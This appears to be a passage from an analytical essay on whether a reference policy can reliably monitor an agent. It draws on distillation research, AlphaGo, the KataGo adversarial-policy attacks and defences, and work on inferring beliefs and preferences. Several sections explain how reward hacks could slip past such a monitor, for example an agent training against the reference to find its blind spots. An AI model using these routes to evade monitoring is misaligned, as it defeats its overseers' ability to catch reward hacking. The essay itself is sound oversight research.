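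A program trained to imitate an expert can make compounding errors, where one mistake leads to more. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces the remedy to DAgger, a 2011 method that trains the learner on the states it reaches itself. The learner acts, an expert gives the right action for each state it reaches, and these answers are added to the training data for the next round. This works if the expert's answers are right wherever the learner goes. A human driver can usually say how to steer a drifting car back onto the road, but it is less clear that a language model can correctly continue a page of faulty algebra.

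### Finishing what a student began

Zhang and colleagues tested this with competition mathematics. They took one student attempt at each problem, kept the first part (the prefix), had the teacher write the rest 16 times, and counted the correct final answers. One teacher was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its student was the base version of the same model, which lacks the later training that makes Qwen3-4B good at reasoning. The other teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and its student was a smaller model from the same family. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and includes results for teachers that had practised on student attempts, a remedy discussed below.

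| Share of the student's attempt kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.99 | 32.76 | 28.91 | 24.82 | 22.36 |
| Qwen3-4B after practice | 54.39 | 50.46 | 49.88 | 48.56 | 47.68 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 46.63 | 40.32 | 37.08 | 37.73 | 36.51 |
| DeepSeek 7B after practice | 49.14 | 44.80 | 43.36 | 44.34 | 43.83 |

Qwen3-4B solves 61% of the problems from scratch but only 29% when continuing from the first half of a student's attempt. Nearly three quarters of its total drop in accuracy occurs within the first 25% of the student's text. The DeepSeek teacher's accuracy drops by only about 10 percentage points in total.

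The student's own accuracy is the baseline. When the student finishes its own partial attempts, it produces ordinary student attempts, so its accuracy stays the same on average wherever the cut falls. Qwen3-4B's student has an accuracy of 12.49%, so the teacher's lead shrinks from 48.5 points at the start to 9.9 after 90% of an attempt. The DeepSeek teacher's student has an accuracy of 29.58%, and the teacher's lead shrinks from 17.1 points to 6.9.

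After practice, Qwen3-4B solves 47.68% of the problems from the same 90% prefixes, more than twice as many as before. Many of the students' attempts could still be rescued, because a writer, unlike a driver who has already crashed, can abandon a bad argument and start again. So most of the accuracy the original teacher lost was due to how it handled the student's text.

Zhang and colleagues don't establish why the two teachers differ so much. The DeepSeek student solves more problems, so more of its prefixes lead toward a correct answer, and it probably also writes more like its teacher. The experiment also lacks a control for length, because the teachers never continued their own attempts, or those of an unrelated model, from the same point. Some of the decline could come from continuing any long text partway through.

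### Wrong attempts and right ones

In *O²PD*, Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a student model, Qwen3-1.7B, and a teacher model, Qwen3-4B, each continue the other's reasoning. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the student alone solves 73.8% and the teacher alone solves 85.8%. The teacher's accuracy falls the later it takes over the student's attempts, while the student's accuracy rises the later it takes over the teacher's.

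Both curves had to end up going this way. If the student writes the whole attempt, the teacher has nothing left to add, so the accuracy is the student's 73.8%. If the teacher writes the whole attempt, the accuracy is the teacher's 85.8%. The teacher's curve would therefore have to fall by the end even if its advice were excellent at every token. How early the fall begins is more informative, and it is striking that Qwen3-4B lost almost half of its accuracy within the first quarter in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

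Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, separated the student's attempts by whether they reached the right answer. The teacher was the same model as the student, but it also saw a reference solution with the final answer. The teacher's accuracy fell markedly when it continued from longer prefixes of incorrect attempts, but stayed stable or improved with longer prefixes of correct ones. So access to the solution didn't reliably stop the teacher from following a wrong line of reasoning.

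The result for correct attempts is also the best available evidence about the effect of length, because the teacher did no worse when given long prefixes of these attempts. The control is imperfect, though, since a long correct prefix contains most of the solution, which could hide any harm from its length. Sorting attempts by outcome also automatically creates part of the difference between correct and failed attempts, because a longer prefix of a failed attempt is more likely to contain the mistake that made it fail.

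Wang and colleagues also tracked the teacher's uncertainty, measured as the running average of its token entropy from the start of the attempt. This uncertainty is almost the same for correct and incorrect attempts at first, but later becomes higher on the incorrect ones. A monitor could record the same quantity for its reference policy and give less weight to divergences where the reference is unusually uncertain. But the difference was found by averaging over many attempts, and it may be too small to classify a single one.

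### Finishing a problem and judging a token

All these measurements count correct final answers. To catch a hack, a monitor needs the teacher to give a low probability to the tokens that make up the hack, which is a different ability from solving the task. A teacher that can't solve a programming task may still give a very low probability to an edit to the test file, while one that can solve it may not, if the preceding text has led up to the edit. None of these groups tested teachers on hacked attempts.

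A teacher that fails a problem can still give useful advice on parts of it. In *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the problems their teacher failed but vary how much each attempt counts in training.

1. Train a copy of the student only on the problems that the teacher solved.
2. For each student attempt at a failed problem, check how much this training raised or lowered the probability of every token in it.
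3. Give more weight to attempts whose tokens became consistently more likely.

On five mathematics and coding benchmarks, this raised the accuracy of two students by 0.5 to 2.7 points over the same training with equal weights. The weights measure how well an attempt fits what the student learned elsewhere, not whether the teacher's advice on it was right. Ai and colleagues chose them because measuring reliability directly, by having the teacher finish each attempt from many points, would take too much compute. A monitor that checked its reference this way would have the same problem.

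The teacher's token probabilities are another concern for monitoring. In Zu and colleagues' plots, the divergence between student and teacher over the teacher's most likely tokens was highest near the start of an attempt and declined towards the end, both before and after training. The teacher's ability to reach the right answer declined over the same stretch, so the two models agreed most where the teacher was least able to correct the attempt.

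Later tokens may simply be easier to predict, because they often carry out a calculation that earlier ones set up. But the same pattern would appear if the teacher's predictions followed the student's mistakes. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, for example, the Mixtral reference predicted more empty messages after several empty ones. If something similar happens after a hack begins, a monitor would register a brief divergence at the first unusual step and agreement afterwards.

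Most of the students here are also weaker than their teachers, but an agent that needs monitoring may be stronger than its reference, as in the Go cases in the next section. Such an agent's text could be unfamiliar to the reference because it is good, whereas teachers find a weak student's text unfamiliar partly because of its mistakes and other flaws.

### The prefix trap

Liao and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft Research, study agents that work in several steps, for example by writing code, running it and reading the result. At each step, the agent has a history of everything it has done and seen so far. The researchers call the dilemma about which histories to train on the "prefix trap". The teacher may give bad advice in the student's own histories, which are the ones relevant to what the student will do. It gives better advice in its own histories, but the student may never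 reach them.

Their error bound has one term for each side of the dilemma. Let $d_t$ be the distribution of histories that the student reaches at step $t$ and $\rho_t$ the distribution used for training. For one problem, with all steps counting equally,

$$\left|\mathcal{R}^\star - \mathcal{L}_\rho\right| \le \sum_t \Big(\underbrace{2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_t, \rho_t)}_{\text{relevance to the student}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \rho_t}\left[\varepsilon_t(h)\right]}_{\text{teacher's reliability}}\Big).$$

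$\mathcal{R}^\star$ is the student's loss against ideal advice in the histories it reaches, and $\mathcal{L}_\rho$ is its loss against the teacher's advice in the training histories. $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and $B$ is the largest possible loss against ideal advice. The error $\varepsilon_t(h)$ is the difference between the student's loss against ideal advice and its loss against the teacher's advice in history $h$.

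The proof first replaces the student's histories with the training histories while keeping the ideal advice, which changes the average loss by at most $2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_t, \rho_t)$. It then replaces the ideal advice with the teacher's, which changes the average loss by at most the average of $\varepsilon_t$.

Suppose the teacher's error is 0.05 on familiar histories and 0.6 on strange ones, and $B = 1$. The student encounters strange histories 50% of the time, and the teacher 10%. Training on the student's histories gives a bound of $0 + 0.325 = 0.325$ per step. Training on the teacher's histories gives a much worse bound of $0.8 + 0.105 = 0.905$, even though the teacher's advice is more accurate on them.

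The numbers in this example aren't unusual. If the loss against the ideal and the loss against the teacher's advice both lie between 0 and $B$, as they do with Jensen–Shannon divergence, moving away from the student's histories always raises the bound. The bound can favour the teacher's histories only if the loss against the teacher can grow far beyond $B$, as KL divergence can when the student gives high probability to something the teacher gives almost none. In the example, the error in strange histories would have to exceed the error in familiar ones by more than 2. The formula describes the dilemma well, but experiments have to show which side matters more in practice.

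The same choice of whose states to use arises in monitoring. Polynomaly queries the reference in the agent's states. Querying the agent in the reference's states instead would avoid the reference's errors in unfamiliar states, but the monitor could miss any hack that the agent begins only in states the reference never reaches.

### Replaying the teacher's histories

Liao and colleagues' method, ReOPD, uses the teacher's histories. It takes a recorded run of the teacher, stops before one of the steps, and lets the student write that step. The teacher then scores the student's tokens as in ordinary distillation. The method picks early steps more often because the longer a recorded history is, the less likely the student would have produced it. Each step is 0.6 times as likely to be picked as the one before, so in a long run the first three steps get about 78% of the training.

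The next table compares this with ordinary distillation on the student's own histories. It shows average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks, where the models could run Python code, and on seven question-answering benchmarks, where they could search Wikipedia.

| Task | Teacher (own accuracy) | Student | Student's histories | Teacher's histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B (55.5) | Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 57.2 |
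| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B (49.9) | Qwen3-4B | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-30B (62.7) | Qwen3-4B | 51.1 | 52.5 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-30B (62.7) | Qwen3-8B | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Search | Qwen3-4B (40.4) | Qwen3-4B | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| Search | Qwen3-8B (41.0) | Qwen3-4B | 39.1 | 39.0 |

Replay helps in mathematics and makes no difference in search. Liao and colleagues infer from the students' results that teachers remain reliable in the student's search histories but not in its mathematical ones, though they didn't measure the teachers' reliability in either task. The tasks also differ in length. Agents could make up to 16 tool calls in mathematics but only 4 in search, which leaves less time to drift. When a single student trained on both tasks together, replay lost its advantage in mathematics, scoring 55.3% against 55.4% for ordinary distillation.

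Accuracy rose most where the gap between teacher and student was narrow, although they write that the gains are largest where it is wide. The Qwen3-4B student began at 45.0% in mathematics. It gained most from replay under the 8B teacher, which was 4.9 points better, and least under the 30B teacher, which was 17.7 points better.

In another experiment, Liao and colleagues kept Qwen3-8B as the teacher and varied which model wrote the histories. The student did best when the teacher had written them itself, and worse when larger or stronger models had, even though stronger models make fewer mistakes. This fits the idea that a teacher gives its best advice on text like its own, regardless of its quality. However, a stronger model's histories may also be further from what the student would do, so both terms of the bound could have grown. The experiment can't separate the two effects because it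 measured only the trained student's accuracy.

If the familiarity explanation is right, a capable trusted policy could misjudge an agent whose work is better than its own, just because the work is unfamiliar.

Replay is attractive even where it doesn't raise accuracy, because training the student requires no tool calls and generating its text is at least four times as fast.

### Trusting only the early steps

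Another remedy keeps the student's own text but trains on the teacher's scores for only the first part of it. Zu and colleagues use the first 20% of each attempt. In their tests, this worked better than training on the whole attempt, while training on the last 20% was worse than either. Agreement between the models also rose in the remaining 80%, so the early corrections carried over to later text.

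The full method improved on ordinary distillation by 1.9, 4.8 and 5.3 points for three pairs of models. It combines the restriction to early tokens with a new way of measuring the divergence. Zu and colleagues separated the two effects for one pair, and the new measure contributed more. The student and the teacher disagree most on early tokens, so training on them may help because there is more to learn there, rather than because the teacher is more reliable.

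Cutting every attempt at a fixed number of tokens has worked less well. In tests by Zu and colleagues, a method of this kind changed accuracy by +0.4, −0.6 and +1.5 points. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, fixed-length cutting lowered accuracy for two model sizes and left it unchanged for the third.

Their own method uses the teacher's scores throughout correct attempts but only for the first 100 tokens of incorrect ones (for Qwen3-4B), with a different direction of KL divergence for each. It scored 2.1 to 2.7 points higher than ordinary self-distillation. Versions that cut all attempts short, or none, did worse. Training on mathematics with this method also harmed the model's coding less, with Qwen3-4B losing 6.2 points instead of 11.1.

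This method needs a verifier that can tell which attempts are correct. Successful hacks pass the verifier, so the method would count them as correct and treat the teacher as reliable throughout each one.

### Training the teacher on the student's states

Zhang and colleagues change the teacher instead, with a method called student-prefix teacher adaptation.

1. Collect attempts from the student and cut each one at a random point between 1% and 90% of its length.
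2. Have the teacher write eight continuations of each, and reward those that end in the correct answer. Only the teacher's own tokens count in this training, so it doesn't learn to write like the student.
3. Freeze the teacher and use it for ordinary distillation.

This produced the "after practice" rows of the first table. The practice also made both models better teachers. Qwen3-4B's student reached 35.30% instead of 31.52%, and the DeepSeek teacher's student reached 33.23% instead of 30.20%. The DeepSeek student had started at 29.58%, so ordinary distillation had hardly helped it. For a third pair the gain was only 0.82 points, which Zhang and colleagues don't treat as an established improvement because they trained each model only once.

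To check whether any extra training would have helped as much, they gave other copies of the first two teachers the same amount of practice on whole problems. With these teachers, the students reached 31.97% and 32.36%. So in the first pair nearly all the gain came from practising on the student's text, while in the second most of it came from extra training of any kind.

Qwen3-4B became a better teacher even though its score when solving problems alone fell from 60.99% to 54.39%. People who choose a reference policy by how well it solves problems alone could therefore pick the worse judge. Ideally, they would test candidates in the states where they intend to consult them.

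| Remedy | Source | Gain over comparable training | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the first 20% of each attempt, with a new divergence | Zu and colleagues | 1.9 to 5.3 points | nothing beyond the two models |
| Cut incorrect attempts early, with two divergences | Wang and colleagues | 2.1 to 2.7 points | a verifier and reference solutions |
| Replay the teacher's histories | Liao and colleagues | −0.1 to 2.7 points | recorded runs of the teacher |
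| Give attempts different weights | Ai and colleagues | 0.5 to 2.7 points on single benchmarks | a record of which problems the teacher solved |
| Train the teacher on student attempts | Zhang and colleagues | 0.8 to 3.8 points | a verifier and attempts from the student |

The gains come from different models, benchmarks and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. All of them are improvements in student performance, and a remedy that improves training could leave a monitor's error rates unchanged.

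For a monitor, training the reference on the agent's states looks like the most direct fix, because the reference lacks experience in those states. But it also weakens the grounds for trusting the reference. The training rewards answers that a verifier accepts, so if the verifier has a flaw, the reference may learn to exploit it just as the agent did. Both would then produce the hack, and the divergence between them would be small. Before relying on the retrained reference, people would have to test it again with a measure of success other than the verifier used in training.

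## Go: a good move judged improbable and a lost position judged won

In the board game Go, people can check a judge's verdict against the result. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones, and at the end the rules determine the winner. Winning is exactly what the designers of a Go program want, so a program trained to win has no separate proxy to exploit, and its strange moves aren't reward hacking, whether they are good or bad.

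### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned how people play from expert games, then improved by playing against itself. One of its networks gave a probability for each possible move, another predicted the winner, and AlphaGo used both to search through possible continuations.

AlphaGo played the 37th move of the second game. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing it at 1 in 10,000. Google Arts & Culture attributes the figure to AlphaGo's own calculation of what a player would choose, so it presumably comes from the network trained on expert games. About 325 points were still free, so a player choosing at random would have played the move about 30 times as often as that network predicted.

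Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Others were impressed, including the professional Michael Redmond, who called it "creative" and "unique" (quoted in The Daily Omnivore's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, 2024). AlphaGo won the game, and Hassabis, whose company built the program, says the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it about a hundred moves after it was played.

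The win doesn't prove that this move decided the game. An Younggil, another professional quoted by The Daily Omnivore, also praised Lee's reply and thought control changed hands several times before the endgame. Playing the position out many times, with and without the move, would be a better test of its effect. But none of these accounts supports the first impression that the move was a mistake.

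### A good move at 9.2 nats

If AlphaGo was certain to play the move, its divergence from the model of human play in that position was

$$1 \times \ln \frac{1}{0.0001} = \ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2 \text{ nats}.$$

The figure for AlphaGo's move 37 is 9.2 nats, compared with only 2.65 nats between the two drivers at the bridge. It is close to the 10-nat budget that Cohen and colleagues gave their language-model teachers for a whole conversation. Those teachers used the budget to send more empty messages, whereas move 37 was a strong move.

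The timing of the divergence doesn't distinguish the two cases. A monitor would look for a sudden jump to detect an agent switching to a new policy, but move 37 is also a sudden jump.

A limit on total divergence would be useless in Go anyway. Suppose the model gives its top move a probability of 40% and the program always plays that move. They agree on the best move every time, but the program still diverges by $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$ nats per move, because it plays the move with probability 1. It would exceed a budget of 10 nats on its eleventh move. A monitor would have to check single moves instead, and by that measure move 37 stands out.

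A policy can also judge a person's good move improbable. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game helped him to his only win, and Google DeepMind gives it the same odds of 1 in 10,000. Both moves got such low odds because the model predicts what experts typically do.

However, both moves are famous because they worked. Most free points on a Go board are bad places to play, and a good model of experts gives those a tiny probability too. A very improbable move by a player of ordinary strength is therefore probably a blunder. It is much weaker evidence of a blunder when the player is stronger than the people the model imitates.

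AlphaGo used move probabilities to guide its search towards promising moves, but the search could still choose an improbable move if its continuations led to more predicted wins. A monitor could likewise treat a surprising action as a reason to examine its consequences, but its judgement would then depend on how well it forecast them.

### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Like AlphaGo, it uses a network to propose moves and estimate its chance of winning, and it searches ahead to improve on the network's proposals. With 4,096 positions searched per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

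Wang and colleagues trained an opponent, the adversary, specifically to beat it.

1. The adversary starts with a random network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. To choose a move, it searches ahead and uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It learns only from its own moves, so it learns to exploit KataGo rather than to imitate it.
4. When it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo, or to one that searches more.

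The adversary can run KataGo's network on any position but can't see its weights. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The trained adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring.

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
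| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo still lost most games when it searched 10 million positions per move, about 2,400 times as many as in the second row. A search of that size takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The adversary isn't a good Go player. Wang and colleagues let the public play against it on a Go server, and it loses to most amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats everyone else.

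KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a game it goes on to lose. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. In some games it swings wildly before settling on a prediction of loss. The adversary's own estimates are less confident and change more slowly.

KataGo's network learned to make these estimates from games against itself. In such a game, neither side would be likely to detect the threat to the ring, so the player who built the ring might well win. The estimate may therefore be roughly right for self-play but badly wrong against this opponent. KataGo's record against professionals doesn't show that the estimate is reliable here, because professionals didn't steer their games into these positions.

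A monitor that compared the adversary's moves with KataGo's would probably raise an alarm, because many of the moves are poor by ordinary standards. But if people then checked KataGo's forecast to see whether the strange moves mattered, they would find an easy win predicted for KataGo and dismiss a correct alarm until it was too late to save the game.

Consulting a second program may not help, because other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so it should not win any of these games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned its strategy without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving it nine free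 stones. A panel of judges is safer if its members learned in different ways, so here the amateurs would add more than another superhuman program.

### Patching the blind spot

The previous section's most direct remedy for an unreliable teacher was to train it on the student's states, and KataGo's developers did something similar. From December 2022, they began 0.08% of its practice games in positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the patched program. The retrained adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different ring attack.

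Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others.

The second defence was nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, then a new adversary trained against the improved KataGo. Each version of KataGo learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games.

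The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such networks learn a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it searches enough.

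| Defence | Positions searched per move | Won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these adversaries used some form of the ring attack. People find the variants similar and about equally easy to defend against, but a defence learned against one didn't reliably work against the next. Another adversary found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. That adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

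The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round contest when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. Finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much. With the network type ruled out, they suspect the cause is that the programs learn only from games against themselves, though they didn't test this.

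These results matter most for a monitor that an agent can train against. If an agent's reward includes a penalty for diverging from the reference, the agent gets information about the reference's outputs throughout training, much as the adversary got information about KataGo's. Retraining the reference on the agent's past behaviour would fix the weaknesses already found, but further training of the agent could uncover others. The comparison is loose because the adversary's only goal was to defeat KataGo, while most agents have other things to learn. An agent that trains without access to the reference would have to find such a weakness by chance.

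### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Move 37 raises the different problem of a judge that is weaker than the agent. One possible solution is to teach the judge what the agent has learned. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this in chess by teaching AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. But *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network still represents many human chess concepts, so AlphaZero and the grandmasters had some concepts in common.

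Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, a list of numbers $v$. To find one, they take a position and compare the line of play AlphaZero prefers with a worse line that it considered. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's activity after $t$ moves of the better and the worse line, they look for the solution to

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \text{ for every } t.$$

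The condition requires the concept to be at least as present throughout the better line as in the worse one. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, keeps the description short. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something.

This produces many candidates, some of them familiar and some useful in only one position. Two filters reduce the number.

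1. Take an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom finds the right move in positions where the concept applies. Train it on some of these positions and test it on others. Keep the concept if this helps more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.
2. Check whether patterns from AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than patterns from human games do. If not, discard it as probably known already.

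The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked an opposing pawn to advance, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The benefit of this detour appears only several moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead because the advanced pawn has left the black king exposed. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose.

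Each grandmaster solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The grandmasters received no names or explanations for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each change was a whole number of puzzles, this mix of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still probably be more than luck, but that would be less certain than the published figure suggests.

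Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and seeing the first solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. The study had no second group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, which would have helped to separate this effect from learning the concepts.

An answer in this study is correct if it matches AlphaZero's move, so the gains measure how much more often the grandmasters agreed with the stronger player. For a monitor, more agreement means fewer false alarms like the one move 37 would have caused, but it also makes the judge less independent. People who learned from KataGo to evaluate rings of stones would learn to think the rings were safe. AlphaZero's results against other players confirm its strength, which is a good reason to accept its lessons. An agent suspected of reward hacking has no such record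 under the true reward, and learning its concepts could make a hack look reasonable to the judge.

The study also tested whether grandmasters could find the moves, which is harder than judging them, because a judge sees the move and can ask for the continuation that justifies it. The grandmasters praised several of AlphaZero's ideas after seeing the solutions. The study didn't test whether they could tell its good ideas from equally surprising bad ones, which would be a more relevant test for oversight.

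### What Go leaves out

Go settles these disputes because everyone agrees on the goal and the game ends with a result, though observers can still get the goal slightly wrong. According to one of AlphaGo's creators, as reported by The Daily Omnivore, the program maximises its probability of winning, not its margin of victory. A spectator who assumes that players want as many points as possible will mistake moves that safely protect a small lead for errors.

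The result of a game can also depend on a scoring convention. The first adversary Wang and colleagues trained beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search, using 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It left a few stones in territory KataGo controlled and got KataGo to pass, which ended the game. Human players would normally agree that such stones are lost and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules KataGo used, the stones stayed on the board, so KataGo didn't score the territory around them. The adversary won by the written rules, but many players would say it had exploited the scoring. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

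People disagree about much more in traffic or epidemic control than they do about scoring in Go. For example, they may weigh political consequences against infections differently. These problems also have no final move that settles the result, and nobody can replay a city's epidemic from the same day with a different decision. Move 37 proved useful about a hundred moves later, and a monitor that has to decide on the day can't wait that long.

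AlphaGo and the commentators could also see the whole board, so they disagreed only about what would follow from move 37. An agent and its reference policy often have less information in common, like the two drivers who disagreed about whether the bridge was open.

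## The same goal and different beliefs

In the video game Lunar Lander, players fire a main engine and two side thrusters to land a small spacecraft between two flags. They often crash even though they are trying to land. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) suggest in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that many of these bad moves would be good ones if the physics were what the players think it is, and they inferred these mistaken beliefs from the players' actions. A monitor that could infer an agent's beliefs this way might distinguish unusual beliefs from a wrong goal.

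### Inferring mistaken physics from bad landings

In the model that Reddy and colleagues use, a player has a reward $R$ and an internal model $T$, which gives the state $s'$ that the player expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The value that the player expects from an action is

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)},$$

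and the player takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. $V(s')$ is roughly the value of the best action in the next state. Because the average uses the player's physics and not the real physics, an action can have a high value for the player and still end in a crash.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual family of methods for inferring a goal from behaviour, typically assumes that $T$ is the real physics and solves for $R$. Reddy and colleagues instead use tasks where they know $R$ and look for the $T$ that makes the player's actions most probable.

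Several internal models can explain the same actions equally well. If a player always flies to the same landing site, a model in which every action leads straight to that site fits the player's actions perfectly. Reddy and colleagues therefore used nine landing sites, so that one internal model had to explain flights to all of them.

Twelve people each played 45 games with assistance and 45 without, in varying order. The candidates for the players' internal physics were 100 random settings of seven parameters, such as engine power and game speed. The players' actions best fitted a game slower than the real one. When a player pressed a control, the assistant used this slower physics to predict the state the player expected the spacecraft to reach. It then took the action that would bring the real spacecraft closest to that state.

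With assistance, the players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The spacecraft's average speed fell by 30%, and the players increased their actions from 18 to 84 per minute, which helped them keep it stable. They also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
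|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |

The assistant could replace the players' actions with different ones, yet the players felt that the game followed their intentions better.

These results don't prove that the players believed the game was slower. Someone who knows the physics but reacts too slowly might act similarly, and Reddy and colleagues mention that people may know the real physics and still plan with a simpler version. A slower spacecraft is also easier to fly whatever the player believes, and the study had no condition that only slowed the spacecraft down. The evidence from simulated players is easier to interpret because their beliefs are known. One simulated player acted as if inertia didn't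 exist, and the method recovered exactly that belief.

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether the inferred beliefs help to infer goals. In a simulated grid, a player had mixed up what the controls do. A standard method learned the wrong reward when it assumed the player understood the controls, but learned accurate rewards when it used the inferred beliefs. Learning beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than first learning the beliefs on tasks with known rewards.

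*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulates a similar error in Lunar Lander, with demonstrators who misjudge how strongly a unit of engine power accelerates the spacecraft. Those who overestimate the acceleration tend to use too little power to reach the landing pad. An observer who assumed that these demonstrators knew the physics might conclude that they wanted to land short of the pad.

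A monitor with access to an agent's beliefs could give them to the reference policy and repeat the comparison, which would remove false alarms like the one at the bridge. But the method for inferring those beliefs needs tasks on which the agent's goal is known, and we can't be sure of an untrusted agent's goal. If the agent pursued a different goal during these tasks, the method would wrongly attribute its actions to false beliefs.

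### One call in poker, two explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that this difficulty is general. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, a very strong hand. Only one pair of hidden cards would let Bob beat her, but he is playing as confidently as if he had it. Alice calls, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and judge from his confidence that he will.

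Suppose she would win or lose 1 unit by calling, compared with folding.

| Alice wants | Her belief that she has the better hand | Value of calling to her |
|---|---|---|
| the money | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Bob to win | 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

Her goals are exact opposites in the two explanations, but the different beliefs fully offset this, so both predict the same choice. Her preference is also equally strong in both, so a model that allows for random mistakes can't distinguish them either.

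Armstrong and Mindermann use the word planner for everything that turns a goal into behaviour, including beliefs, reasoning and mistakes. A planner $p$ takes a reward $R$ and produces a policy. An observer who sees a person's policy $\pi$ is looking for a pair with $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward can be part of such a pair, because one planner produces $\pi$ whatever reward it is given. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

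Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simple explanations does not exclude every absurd pair. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and for some absurd pairs that program is about as short as possible.

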